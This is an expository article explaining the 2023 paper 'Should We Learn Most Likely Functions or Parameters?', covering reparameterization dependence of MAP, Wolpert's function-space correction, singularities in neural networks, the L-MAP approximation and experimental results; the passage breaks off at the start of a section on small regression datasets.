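# Most likely functions or most likely parameters: the 2023 paper by Qiu, Rudner, Kapoor and Wilson

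## Why can the most likely parameters give a function that is not the most likely one?

*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* is a machine-learning paper by Shikai Qiu, Tim G. J. Rudner, Sanyam Kapoor and Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, presented at NeurIPS in 2023. A machine-learning model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training usually finds the parameter values that are most probable given the data. But the people who use the model care about the function those values define, such as the rule that turns an image into a label or a location into a temperature. Qiu and colleagues observe that the most probable parameters do not necessarily define the most probable function, and they ask which of the two training should look for.

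### What ordinary training maximizes

The model is a function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters, such as the coefficients of a polynomial or the connection weights of a neural network. A value of θ specifies a function only when it is put into the model's formula.

Bayesian statistics attaches probabilities to the parameters. The prior, p(θ), is the probability of the parameters before the data. The likelihood, p(D|θ), is the probability of the data D given the parameters. The posterior, p(θ|D), is the probability of the parameters after the data, and Bayes' rule obtains it by multiplication. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) give the standard statement in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*:

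p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) · p(D|θ)

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor that does not depend on θ". Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation keeps only the value with the highest posterior density. Qiu and colleagues call it parameter-space MAP, or PS-MAP, when the density is over parameters.

Many people who train models never write down a prior, yet standard regularized training is PS-MAP under another name. To see this, take the logarithm of the posterior and change its sign, so that maximizing becomes minimizing. Suppose that each target y equals f_θ(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The negative log likelihood is then the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Suppose also that each parameter has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance α². The negative log prior is the sum of the squared parameters divided by 2α², again plus a constant. Multiplying everything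 by 2σ² leaves the quantity to minimize:

Σ (y − f_θ(x))² + (σ²/α²) · Σ θ²

This is squared error with an ℓ2 penalty, usually called weight decay. A narrow prior (small α) gives a heavy penalty. For classification, the likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the correct labels, and its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss. If we replace the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, the penalty becomes a sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 penalty used in LASSO.

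The equivalence holds when the penalty is part of the loss. Some optimizers instead shrink the weights in a separate step. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the two procedures coincide for plain stochastic gradient descent but not for adaptive optimizers such as Adam. A network trained with Adam and separate weight decay is therefore only loosely a PS-MAP estimate.

### Density is probability per unit of length

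A continuous parameter has probability zero of being exactly 0.7. Its density at 0.7 is the probability of a small interval around 0.7 divided by the interval's length. MAP estimation uses only the height of the density, and that height depends on how one measures length.

Suppose that one changes the axis. If every interval becomes three times as long, the density falls to a third everywhere and the peak stays where it was. If some parts of the axis stretch more than others, the density falls most where the stretching is greatest, and the peak can move. The rule follows from the fact that an interval must contain the same probability in either coordinate. A short interval of length dθ contains probability p(θ)dθ. In a new coordinate θ′ the same interval has length |dθ′/dθ| · dθ, so the new density is

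p′(θ′) = p(θ) / |dθ′/dθ|

Statisticians call such a change a reparameterization. It writes the same model in other coordinates, without changing which functions the model contains or how probable they are. Yan and colleagues show that if one transforms the prior by the rule, the posterior transforms by the same rule, and every range of parameter values keeps its probability. But the posterior's highest point in the new coordinates may not correspond to its highest point in the old ones.

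Changing coordinates does not multiply the likelihood by a stretching factor, because the likelihood is a probability of data and not a density over θ. The maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior, therefore defines the same function in all coordinates.

### A bump of unknown height

Qiu and colleagues open with a regression model whose curve is the sum of two bell-shaped bumps. The positions and widths of the bumps are fixed, and their heights are exp(θ_L) and exp(θ_R). Each parameter has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. The curve given by the most probable parameters differs greatly from the most probable curve.

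A single bump is enough to show the mechanism. Let its height be h = exp(θ), with the same prior on θ. Two such curves with heights h₁ and h₂ differ at every point x in proportion to h₁ − h₂, so distance along the h axis is also distance between functions. The density over h can therefore stand in for the density over functions. (Models with many parameters need the more general formula that the next section derives.)

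Before any data, the density over θ peaks at θ = 0, which gives a height of exp(0) = 1. For the density over h, the rule requires division by dh/dθ, which equals exp(θ), or h itself:

p(h) ∝ (1/h) · exp(−(log h)² / (2 · 1.44))

The factor 1/h raises the density at small heights. Setting the derivative of the log density with respect to log h to zero gives −log h/1.44 − 1 = 0, so the peak lies at h = exp(−1.44), or about 0.24. Under the same model, the most probable parameter therefore gives a bump about four times as high as the most probable function does.

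On the θ axis, the interval from 0 to 0.1 has probability 0.033, and the equally long interval from −1.5 to −1.4 has probability 0.016, about half as much. On the h axis, the first interval runs from 1 to 1.105, while the second shrinks and runs from 0.223 to 0.247. Dividing each interval's probability by its new length gives densities of about 0.32 and 0.68. The less probable interval has the higher density on the h axis because its probability is spread over a shorter length.

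One observation of the height, with value 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, adds the term −(1 − h)²/(2s²) to the log posterior over θ and to the one over h. This term and the prior over θ are both largest at h = 1, so PS-MAP still gives 1. The log posterior over h also keeps the term −log h, the logarithm of the factor 1/h, which pulls the estimate below 1 by an amount that depends on s.

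| Data | Height at the peak over θ | Height at the peak over h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.24 |
| One observation of 1, noise 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| One observation of 1, noise 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Informative data shrink the gap because the likelihood grows sharper and comes to dominate the sum, while the stretching term stays the same. The two-bump model fits this pattern. Its data determine θ_L well, and the disagreement lies in θ_R, so Qiu and colleagues plot the posterior only over θ_R.

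The same thing happens with coordinates that statisticians commonly use. Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, consider a single trial that ends in success, with a uniform prior on the chance of success. The posterior density over the chance peaks at 1. The density over the log odds peaks at a value that corresponds to a chance of 2/3, and the density over the odds peaks at one that corresponds to 1/3, which is below one half even though the only trial succeeded. The posterior mean of the chance is 2/3 whichever coordinate one uses to calculate it. Druilhet and Marin attribute the problem to the choice of measure, that is, the unit of length against which one takes the density, and they find no clear justification for the usual choice. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026) draws the same contrast between the MAP estimate, which generally depends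 on the reference measure, and the posterior mean, which does not.

The disagreement also becomes small here with more data. In a case study for the statistical software Stan, Bob Carpenter uses the same uniform prior with ten trials and four successes. The posterior mode corresponds to a chance of 0.40 when the parameter is the chance itself and 0.42 when it is the log odds. After one trial, the gap was a third.

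In his case study, Carpenter also rewrites the program in log odds without dividing by the stretching factor, and the optimizer returns 0.40 again. Minimizing the same loss in new coordinates gives the same answer, but the answer changes when one treats the prior and posterior as densities in those coordinates, as the definition of MAP requires.

### Inverting the weights

Weight decay is popular because it keeps weights small, and small weights tend to give smooth functions. An example in the appendix of Qiu and colleagues' paper suggests that this preference for smooth functions comes at least partly from the coordinates chosen for the parameters, rather than from the model itself.

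Take one weight θ with a standard Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−θ²/2), and describe it by its inverse, θ′ = 1/θ. The derivative has absolute value 1/θ², so dividing by it multiplies the density by θ². Expressed in terms of the old weight, the density over θ′ is proportional to

θ² · exp(−θ²/2)

The new density is zero at θ = 0, where the original prior had its peak, and is highest at θ = ±√2, or about ±1.41. The probability that the weight lies between −0.1 and 0.1 is unchanged. But a procedure that climbs to the highest density now moves away from zero instead of toward it.

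Qiu and colleagues tried this on a linear model with radial basis features, in which the predicted curve is a weighted sum of bumps centred at different points. They used PS-MAP to fit it to noisy observations of a simple function, with a Gaussian likelihood and a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, once in the original coordinates and once in the inverted ones. In the original coordinates, weight decay kept the weights small. In the inverted coordinates, the fit used more bumps with non-zero weights, and the learned function was less smooth. This single example shows that the peak still shifts when the model is fitted to data, and that the shift changes the predicted curve. It doesn't measure how often or how badly predictions suffer.

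### Can any parameter setting be made the winner?

The abstract of the paper goes further and claims that, for any setting of the parameters, some reparameterization makes that setting maximize the posterior. Pick a target value θ₀, as bad as one likes, and define

θ′ = (θ − θ₀)³

With several parameters, one cubes each component separately. The derivative is 3(θ − θ₀)², so by the rule the posterior density in the new coordinate is

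p′(θ′|D) = p(θ|D) / (3(θ − θ₀)²)

At θ = θ₀ the denominator is zero. As long as the original posterior density there is above zero, the new density is infinite, and θ₀ wins whatever the data were. (The appendix prints two signs the wrong way round at this point. The logarithm of the inverse derivative should be added to the objective, not subtracted, and it should go to plus infinity at θ₀, not minus infinity. The conclusion stands.)

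θ₀ is a single point, so it has probability zero, and its infinite density is not strong support for it. Yan and colleagues point out that one can set the density of a normal distribution to zero at 42 without changing the distribution. One could remove the infinite value at θ₀ in the same way, but this would not fix PS-MAP, because the density still grows without limit as θ approaches θ₀ from either side. It grows because the cubic maps everything within 0.1 of θ₀ to within 0.001 of zero, a hundredfold compression, and the compression increases closer to θ₀.

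A sceptic might also object that the cubic is not a fair change of coordinates. It is invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. A small linear term removes this objection:

θ′ = (θ − θ₀)³ + δ(θ − θ₀), with δ > 0

Now the derivative is 3(θ − θ₀)² + δ, which is never zero, so the change is smooth in both directions. The density at θ₀ is p(θ₀|D)/δ, which is finite, but we can make it as high as we like by choosing a small enough δ.

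For example, suppose the posterior over θ is a standard Gaussian, θ₀ = 3 and δ = 0.01. In the old coordinate, the density is 0.40 at θ = 0 and 0.0044 at θ = 3, so it is about ninety times higher at θ = 0. In the new coordinate, it is about 0.015 at θ = 0 and 0.44 at θ = 3. The exact peak is at about θ = 2.995, and shifting the centre of the cubic very slightly would move it to 3. The change of coordinate doesn't affect the probability that θ lies within 0.1 of 3, which remains a little under one in a thousand.

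Once δ is fixed, the smooth version gives θ₀ only a finite advantage, which strong enough evidence against θ₀ can overcome. So for any data set and any θ₀ with non-zero posterior density, there are smooth coordinates in which θ₀ has the highest density, but no single smooth choice of this kind works for every possible data set. Only the pure cubic does, because it makes the density at θ₀ infinite.

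The argument proves that the peak of a parameter posterior depends partly on the choice of coordinates. "Most probable parameters" is an incomplete description until we say how to measure length in parameter space, and the model's probabilities do not determine that choice. The argument does not show that the usual coordinates work badly. The cubic had to be built around a θ₀ chosen in advance as the peak, and nobody trains a network that way. We discuss in a later section whether this dependence on coordinates does harm in the coordinates people use.

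## How is the most likely function computed, and why does this break on neural networks?

One way to measure a change in the parameters is by how much it changes the function. Wolpert (1993) built a training method on this idea in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*. He added a correction term to the usual loss to find a neural network's most probable function instead of its most probable weights.

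### Wolpert's correction term

Wolpert assumes that the number of possible inputs is finite, since real measuring devices have finite accuracy. A function is then a long list of numbers, namely its outputs at every input. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. In the simplest case there are as many weights as numbers in the list, so J is square. The absolute value of its determinant, |det J|, is then the factor by which the network stretches a small region of weight space when it maps the region to functions. The rule for changing coordinates carries over from a single parameter:

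density of the function = posterior density of the weights / |det J|

Taking the logarithm and changing its sign gives the usual loss plus the correction term, ln |det J|.

The term is low where large changes to the weights hardly alter the function. A few bits are enough to write such weights down imprecisely and still specify nearly the same function. Wolpert therefore reads the correction as an automatic form of minimum description length, the principle of preferring the hypothesis with the shortest description. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cite his paper when making a similar argument in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. The correction also raises the density of some networks with removed hidden units, shared weights or ignored inputs.

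A short description in this sense doesn't require small weights. In one of Wolpert's examples, a unit has output tanh(w) and a prior on w proportional to exp(−αw²). The tanh curve levels off at −1 and 1, so a large weight can change a lot with little effect on the output. Before any data, the most probable weight is 0, but the density over outputs peaks where αw = tanh(w). For α = 0.2, this gives w ≈ ±5 and an output within 0.0001 of ±1. Without weight decay, and with only one training example for the input, the corrected loss has no minimum and the weight grows without limit.

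Since the correction term does not depend on the data, one could try to absorb it into the prior by multiplying the prior by |det J|, which cancels the division. Ordinary, uncorrected training then finds the most probable function under the new prior. Wolpert objects that the new prior expresses a different belief about functions, so it changes the posterior average, which is the average of all functions' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. In the earlier example of a bump with height exp(θ), the new prior would raise the average height before any data from 2.05 to 8.67. Keeping the original average requires correcting the training instead.

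### From a list of inputs to an evaluation distribution

Most models have fewer parameters than a function has outputs, so their functions form a surface inside the space of all possible lists of outputs. An ordinary density is zero off this surface and infinite on it. Wolpert therefore suggested using the density per unit of surface area, and Qiu and colleagues build on his suggestion.

Let the model have P parameters and K outputs, and compare functions at M inputs, with MK at least P. The Jacobian J now has MK rows and P columns. A tiny box of parameters with volume dθ lands on the surface as a tiny slanted box with volume √det(JᵀJ) · dθ. Both boxes contain the same probability, so the prior density over functions is

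p(f_θ) = p(θ) · det(JᵀJ)^(−1/2)

With one parameter, √det(JᵀJ) is the speed at which the list of outputs moves as the parameter changes. The formula assumes that different parameters give different functions. If each function comes from the same number of equally probable parameter settings, as usually happens when the hidden units can be renumbered, the density is multiplied by a constant and its peak does not move.

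The finite list leaves open which inputs to use. The matrix JᵀJ is a sum with one term J(x)ᵀJ(x) for each input x. Qiu and colleagues give each input a weight, let the list grow until it fills the input space, and divide by the total weight, which adds only a constant to the log determinant. The sum becomes an average over an evaluation distribution p_X:

𝒥(θ) = E[J(X)ᵀJ(X)], with X drawn from p_X

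Putting this function-space matrix into the log posterior gives the objective of function-space MAP, or FS-MAP:

log p(f_θ|D) = Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, f_θ) + log p(θ) − ½ log det 𝒥(θ) + constant

The sum runs over the training examples. The first two terms are the PS-MAP objective, and the third is the correction. Wolpert's finite list is the special case where p_X puts equal weight on each of M inputs.

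The limit needs care because spaces of functions with continuous inputs are infinite-dimensional and have no standard volume for defining a density. Qiu and colleagues start from finite lists instead, and they expect, but have not proved, that other definitions would agree. In *FSP-Laplace*, Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) use a definition that needs no volume. A function is a "weak mode" if, as r shrinks to zero, no other function has more probability within distance r of itself. On a smooth surface with P dimensions, this definition picks out the peak of the surface density. They apply it to a Gaussian process prior, which assigns probabilities to functions directly, so there is no parameter prior to convert and their training loss needs no determinant.

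### Why the evaluation distribution changes the answer

For a small change dθ of the parameters, the function-space matrix gives

dθᵀ 𝒥 dθ ≈ E‖f_{θ+dθ}(X) − f_θ(X)‖²

The right-hand side is the mean squared difference between the two functions' outputs, so the choice of p_X determines how distance between functions is measured. If a classifier will only be used on natural images, one can restrict p_X to natural images. Two classifiers that disagree only on random noise are then at distance zero.

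Such a choice can move the peak when the model is nonlinear in its parameters. The functions of a nonlinear model usually form a curved surface, and stretching one axis of the surrounding space enlarges some parts of that surface more than others. If the model is linear in its parameters, J is the same everywhere, so the stretch enlarges every part equally and the peak stays where it was.

The density of a function depends on how the inputs are weighted. For example, suppose a wave f_θ(x) = cos(x − θ) has an unknown phase θ, all phases are equally probable, and functions are compared only at x = 0 and x = π/2. The two outputs are cos θ and sin θ, so the possible functions form a circle. If the two inputs have equal weight, every phase has the same density. If the first input has weight 0.8 and the second 0.2, the single entry of 𝒥 becomes 0.8 sin²θ + 0.2 cos²θ, which is 0.2 at θ = 0 and 0.8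 at θ = π/2. The density at θ = 0 is then twice the density at θ = π/2, although neither the prior nor the model has changed.

FS-MAP therefore still depends on how we choose to measure length. But that choice is about which inputs matter, and a user is more likely to have a view on that than on whether to write a weight as θ or 1/θ.

### Why the coordinates cancel

Suppose one writes the model in new coordinates θ′, and let A be the matrix of derivatives dθ/dθ′. By the chain rule the new Jacobian is JA, so the new function-space matrix is Aᵀ𝒥A. The two terms that change are

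log p′(θ′) = log p(θ) + log |det A|

−½ log det(Aᵀ𝒥A) = −½ log det 𝒥 − log |det A|

The extra terms from reparameterization cancel in the sum, and the likelihood has no such term. The smooth cubic reparameterization that could make any chosen θ₀ the peak of a parameter posterior therefore has no effect on the most likely function.

Other matrices also produce this cancellation. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that the peak stays in the same place for any positive-definite matrix converted by the same rule, including one that starts as the identity matrix in the usual coordinates. The reason for choosing 𝒥 is that it measures differences between functions.

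### When the determinant is zero

The formula for the density divides by √det 𝒥. If the determinant is zero at some θ where the prior is nonzero, the density is infinite, and that θ is selected as the most likely whatever the data are, unless its likelihood is zero. Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about when this happens.

Theorem 1 assumes that p_X and the derivatives of the model are continuous. It states that 𝒥 is non-singular exactly when the P functions ∂f/∂θ₁, …, ∂f/∂θ_P are linearly independent on the support of p_X, meaning the inputs that p_X covers. Each of these functions describes the effect of nudging one parameter. They are linearly dependent if some combination of nudges, not all zero, cancels out at every covered input. The proof takes one line. For any direction v in parameter space,

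vᵀ𝒥v = E‖J(X)v‖²

The average of ‖J(x)v‖² over the covered inputs is zero only if J(x)v is zero at all of them. In that case, moving the parameters along v leaves the function unchanged at those inputs to first order.

The same reasoning applies when p_X covers only a finite list of M inputs. The matrix 𝒥 then has rank at most MK, so it is singular everywhere if MK is less than P. This happens when one uses the training inputs as p_X and the network has more parameters than the training set has outputs, as is usual for large networks.

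Theorem 2 is about symmetries. Suppose a matrix Q, other than the identity, rearranges the parameters without changing the function, so that f_θ = f_{Qθ} for all θ. Then 𝒥 is singular at every θ* that Q leaves unchanged. Differentiating f_θ = f_{Qθ} gives J_θ = J_{Qθ}Q, which at θ* becomes J(I − Q) = 0. Since Q is not the identity, I − Q has a non-zero column, and moving the parameters from θ* along that column does not change the function to first order.

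Neural networks have such symmetries because one can swap two hidden units, together with their weights, without changing the output. Take one input and two hidden units, with a smooth activation σ such as tanh:

f(x) = b₁σ(a₁x) + b₂σ(a₂x)

Slightly changing b₁ changes the output in proportion to σ(a₁x), and slightly changing a₁ changes it in proportion to b₁xσ′(a₁x). The second unit has the same expressions with its own weights. When the units are identical, with a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂, these four functions coincide in pairs. Raising b₁ and lowering b₂ by the same amount then leaves the output unchanged, and doing the same to a₁ and a₂ changes it only to second order. Each eigenvalue of 𝒥 is the squared speed at which the function changes along one of 𝒥's principal directions, so two of the eigenvalues are zero. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it is also zero and the density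 is infinite. The network now computes only what a single unit could, but no finite amount of data can outweigh the infinite density.

The density is also higher at weights close to this point. Let δ be the gap between a₁ and a₂, with b₁ and b₂ not zero. A Taylor expansion shows that √det 𝒥 shrinks like δ⁴, so each tenfold reduction of the gap multiplies the density by about ten thousand. The probability of a gap smaller than δ falls in proportion to δ, but the volume of the corresponding functions falls like δ⁵. As with the cubic, the density is infinite at zero gap because the volume shrinks faster than the probability.

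Setting a₁ = a₂ is enough to make two of the effects identical, even if the outgoing weights differ. A zero outgoing weight also suffices, because changing a₁ does nothing when b₁ = 0. Wolpert found both cases in 1993 and took them as arguments for sharing weights and removing units. He also saw that the prior must offset the infinities, or the peak would not depend on the data.

### ReLU networks are singular everywhere

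Networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have a further symmetry. Multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! permutations for a layer with d hidden units, but d scaling factors that can vary continuously. Swapping units makes 𝒥 singular only at special settings, such as when units are identical, whereas continuous rescaling makes it singular at practically every setting. Rescaling alone therefore gives no setting an infinite advantage over the others. Because of this widespread singularity, Qiu and colleagues replace the determinant with a pseudo-determinant, the product of the non-zero eigenvalues.

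This removes the zero but does not give each function a single density. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, warn that a singular matrix of this kind can differ between two sets of weights that define the same function. Their smallest example is the network w₁·ReLU(w₂x). For positive w₂, the only non-zero eigenvalue of 𝒥 is proportional to w₁² + w₂². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but this sum is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Dividing by the square root of the pseudo-determinant therefore gives the first pair a density about seven times higher, before accounting for the prior. Computing the density of the function itself would require adding up the contributions of all the weights that produce it.

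### A small number on the diagonal

To remove the infinities, Qiu and colleagues replace the single point θ with a narrow distribution around it and average log det 𝒥 over that distribution. The logarithm goes to minus infinity at a singular point, but slowly enough for its average over a small neighbourhood to be finite. In directions where the eigenvalue is well above zero, averaging changes almost nothing. Where it is zero, averaging gives some large negative number, which one can write as log ε for a small ε. Adding ε to every diagonal entry of 𝒥 has nearly the same effect:

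−½ log det(𝒥 + εI)

Programmers often add such a jitter to avoid numerical errors, but here it changes which function is most likely. The infinite advantage from the two identical units becomes finite, adding ½ log(1/ε) to the log density for each zero eigenvalue. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the two zero eigenvalues together multiply the density by a million. Enough data can outweigh that, but the size of the advantage depends on ε, which the theory does not determine. Wolpert had proposed a remedy with a similar effect, dividing the prior by λ₁ + tanh(λ₂|det J|), where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants, so that the advantage of singular networks stays bounded.

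On ReLU networks, the jitter can also replace the pseudo-determinant, since each zero eigenvalue contributes the same constant, log ε, but this works only if the number of zero eigenvalues stays the same. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) show in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that this number varies. Their example network has seven parameters, and its function is determined by five numbers in one region of parameter space but only two in another. The second region therefore has three more zero eigenvalues, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ the jitter multiplies the density there by a billion relative to the first, apart from any difference in the other eigenvalues.

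### L-MAP: from a determinant to a perturbation

The amount of computation the determinant requires is a separate obstacle. For a network with ten million parameters, 𝒥 has 10¹⁴ entries. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023), by the same four researchers, calls Wolpert's term computationally infeasible for large networks and uses a different penalty on the function's outputs.

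One can estimate 𝒥 from S inputs drawn from p_X. Each input takes K backward passes through the network, one per output, and computing the determinant then takes time O(SKP²), where O(·) gives the growth in running time up to a constant factor. When SK is smaller than P, a faster method in an appendix by Qiu and colleagues takes O(S²K²P). They tested the estimate on a network with 898 parameters and two outputs. With 800 sampled inputs it was almost exact. With 400 or 200 it was too low, though it still rose and fell with the true value. The low estimates are due to insufficient rank, since 400 inputs with two outputs each supply at most 800 independent directions for 898 parameters, and the jitter has to fill in the rest.

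Their scalable method, Laplacian-regularized MAP or L-MAP, avoids the determinant by making ε large. Write μ₁, …, μ_P for the eigenvalues of 𝒥. Then

log det(𝒥 + εI) = P log ε + Σ log(1 + μᵢ/ε)

If ε is much larger than every eigenvalue, log(1 + μᵢ/ε) is close to μᵢ/ε. The eigenvalues add up to the trace of 𝒥, the sum of its diagonal entries, so

log det(𝒥 + εI) ≈ P log ε + Tr(𝒥)/ε

The first term does not depend on θ and drops out. (The main text of the paper leaves out this term and the factor 1/ε. The appendix includes both, but ends by asking for a small ε where the derivation needs a large one.)

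The trace is easy to estimate without any derivatives. Draw a random change ψ of the weights, with each component an independent Gaussian of mean zero and variance β², and measure how far the outputs move:

d(θ, θ + ψ) = E‖f_{θ+ψ}(X) − f_θ(X)‖² ≈ ψᵀ𝒥ψ

The components of ψ are independent, so the off-diagonal entries of 𝒥 average out and each diagonal entry is multiplied by β². The average of d is therefore β² · Tr(𝒥), up to a small error. (The trace is also half the Laplacian of d, the sum of its second derivatives with respect to ψ, which explains the name.) Changing the sign of the objective and dividing by the number of training examples, N, gives the loss:

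Loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, f_θ) − (1/N) log p(θ) + (λ/β²) · E[d(θ, θ + ψ)]

Here λ = 1/(2εN) sets the strength of the penalty, and in practice it is tuned like weight decay. The first two terms are the standard regularized training objective. Qiu and colleagues fix β at a small value such as 0.001 and draw ψ once per training step.

Computing the penalty requires only forward passes on S evaluation inputs with the original and the perturbed weights. This reduces the extra computation from O(SKP²) to O(SP). For ten million parameters, ten outputs and a hundred evaluation inputs, computing the determinant directly takes on the order of 10¹⁷ operations, the faster route 10¹³, and L-MAP 10⁹.

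L-MAP needs less computation, but it also changes the penalty. The argument for jitter concerned a small ε, which matters only near singular points. An ε larger than every eigenvalue changes the penalty everywhere, and L-MAP is no longer exactly independent of the coordinates. With a log determinant and a tiny jitter, halving an eigenvalue of 0.01 reduces the penalty as much as halving an eigenvalue of 1, but with the trace, halving the larger one reduces it a hundred times as much. L-MAP therefore mostly restrains the directions in which the function is most sensitive to its weights, and its objective has no infinite peaks at identical units.

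Qiu and colleagues compared the two penalties on the 898-parameter network at random weight settings. The approximation became accurate as ε grew relative to the average eigenvalue. It was inaccurate at small ε, but the two penalties still tended to rise together.

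## When did learning the most likely function help, and when did it fail?

Qiu and colleagues first compared FS-MAP with PS-MAP on a regression model for which the function-space matrix has an exact formula. FS-MAP predicted better as long as its assumptions about the noise and the evaluation inputs were right. They then tested L-MAP, the approximation for large networks, on standard benchmarks, where the gains were smaller and less consistent.

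### A test in which the model is correct

The regression model adds up 200 waves on the interval from −1 to 1, a sine and a cosine at each of 100 frequencies. Each wave's coefficient is tanh(θᵢ), which lies between −1 and 1. Without the tanh, the model would be linear in its parameters and the two methods would give the same function.

Qiu and colleagues drew the true parameters from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 10, computed the curve at random inputs and added noise of standard deviation 0.1. They gave both methods the correct prior and noise level. They also gave FS-MAP the correct evaluation distribution, uniform over the interval that supplied the 1,000 test inputs. They ran the experiment with three random seeds.

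FS-MAP found functions with much higher posterior density. This mainly confirms that the optimizer worked, since FS-MAP maximizes that density. It also found flatter minima, measured by the average eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error. That too follows closely from the objective. When a model fits its data well, the Hessian is roughly proportional to 𝒥 with the training inputs as p_X, so a penalty on 𝒥 lowers the curvature. (Whether flatness measured this way means anything is a separate dispute, which the next section takes up.)

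The test error is more informative, because neither method optimizes it directly. FS-MAP had a lower test error than PS-MAP over a wide range of training set sizes. With few training points, PS-MAP's training error fell almost to zero, so it had fitted the noise. FS-MAP's training error stayed near 0.1, the true noise level.

Qiu and colleagues say this setting suits FS-MAP for two reasons. First, the effects of small changes to different parameters are linearly independent, so by Theorem 1 the matrix 𝒥 is never singular. Second, the prior and likelihood match the process that generated the data, so FS-MAP optimizes for the function that is actually most probable.

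The formula for the prior density over functions suggests a third reason. With the uniform p_X, 𝒥 is diagonal, and the log density is

log p(f_θ) = Σ (2 log cosh θᵢ − θᵢ²/200) + constant

Each term in the sum has a dip at θᵢ = 0 and peaks at about ±200, where the coefficient is practically 1 or −1. Most of the true coefficients were also close to 1 or −1, because when the parameters have a standard deviation of 10, about 84% of the coefficients are larger than 0.96 in absolute value. FS-MAP's prior term therefore favours curves like the ones that generated the data, while PS-MAP's favours coefficients near zero, which were rare.

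### The wrong noise level and the wrong inputs

FS-MAP's advantage depends on knowing the noise level, σ. In a second experiment, with 400 training points, Qiu and colleagues gave both methods a wrong value of σ. The objective divides the squared errors by 2σ², so assuming a σ ten times too large reduces the weight of the data to a hundredth, while the correction term keeps its full size. When σ was too large, FS-MAP underfitted and had a high test error.

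PS-MAP stayed fairly stable. Its only term besides the data term is the log prior, which is weak in this model. Moving a parameter from 0 to 3 changes the log prior by 0.045 and FS-MAP's correction by 4.6. When the assumed σ was a third of the true value, the data had nine times their proper weight and dominated both objectives, and the two methods had similar test errors.

Confining the evaluation distribution to inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 also made FS-MAP's predictions worse. Qiu and colleagues conclude that p_X must reflect the inputs at test time. Their own formula for this model, however, implies that the change should make no difference to exact FS-MAP. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the derivatives of tanh(θᵢ), and let Φ contain the average product of each pair of waves over p_X. Then 𝒥 = DΦD, and

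log det 𝒥 = 2 log det D + log det Φ

Only Φ depends on p_X, and Φ does not depend on the parameters, so changing p_X adds a constant and does not move the peak. Although the model is nonlinear, its functions form a flat region rather than a curved surface.

This argument requires a non-singular Φ. On a tenth of the interval, many of the waves look almost alike, and most of Φ's 200 eigenvalues are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to tell from zero. The worse result therefore probably comes from jitter or rounding error. That is still a practical problem, but it is not evidence that the most likely function itself changed.

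The number of evaluation points matters for a similar reason. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with equally spaced points, the test error fell as the number of points rose to 200, then levelled off. They explain that 200 points is the lowest sampling rate that can capture the fastest wave. At a lower rate, a fast wave and a slow one can have the same values at every point, which makes Φ singular. The model also has 200 parameters, and fewer than 200 points cannot determine them all.

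### Is the most likely function closer to the average?

The Bayesian model average, also called the posterior average, is the mean of the posterior over functions. If the model is correct, no other prediction has a lower expected squared error. FS-MAP finds the peak of the same posterior, so one might expect it to come closer to this average than PS-MAP does.

Qiu and colleagues checked this on their two-bump model, setting the standard deviation of the prior on the right-hand bump's parameter to 1.2, 10 and 20. FS-MAP was closer to the average only for the two wider priors.

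A peak need not lie near a mean, because its position depends only on where the density is highest. The mean also depends on how much probability lies elsewhere and how far away it is. The single bump of height exp(θ) from the first section shows the same pattern as the experiment. After one observation of 1 with noise 1, the heights are:

| Prior width | Average height | PS-MAP | FS-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
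| 1.2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 1 | practically 0 |

For the narrow prior, much of the probability lies at heights well above the peak at 0.32, which raises the average to 0.88. A wide prior gives a lot of probability to heights near zero, since θ = −5 corresponds to a height of 0.007. It gives just as much to enormous heights, but the observation rules those out. Most of the remaining probability is then at heights near zero, so the average moves toward the peak.

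Qiu and colleagues say that with plenty of data, the posterior over functions approaches a Gaussian, whose peak and mean coincide. The single-bump example is consistent with this. With noise of 0.1 and a prior width of 1.2, the average height is 0.99, the same as FS-MAP's. But PS-MAP's height differs from the average by only a tenth of the noise, so it hardly matters which estimate is closer.

The model built from waves gives a more extreme example. Without any data, positive and negative coefficients are equally probable, so the average curve is zero everywhere, and PS-MAP returns this curve. FS-MAP returns a curve whose coefficients are all nearly 1 or −1, with arbitrary signs, and its expected squared error is about twice that of PS-MAP. Favoring extreme coefficients can help only once the data have determined most of the signs.

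### L-MAP on small regression datasets

Nobody knows the true prior for real data. Qiu and colleagues used simple Gaussian priors on network weights, so they expected L-MAP to help less on real data than FS-MAP did in the controlled test.

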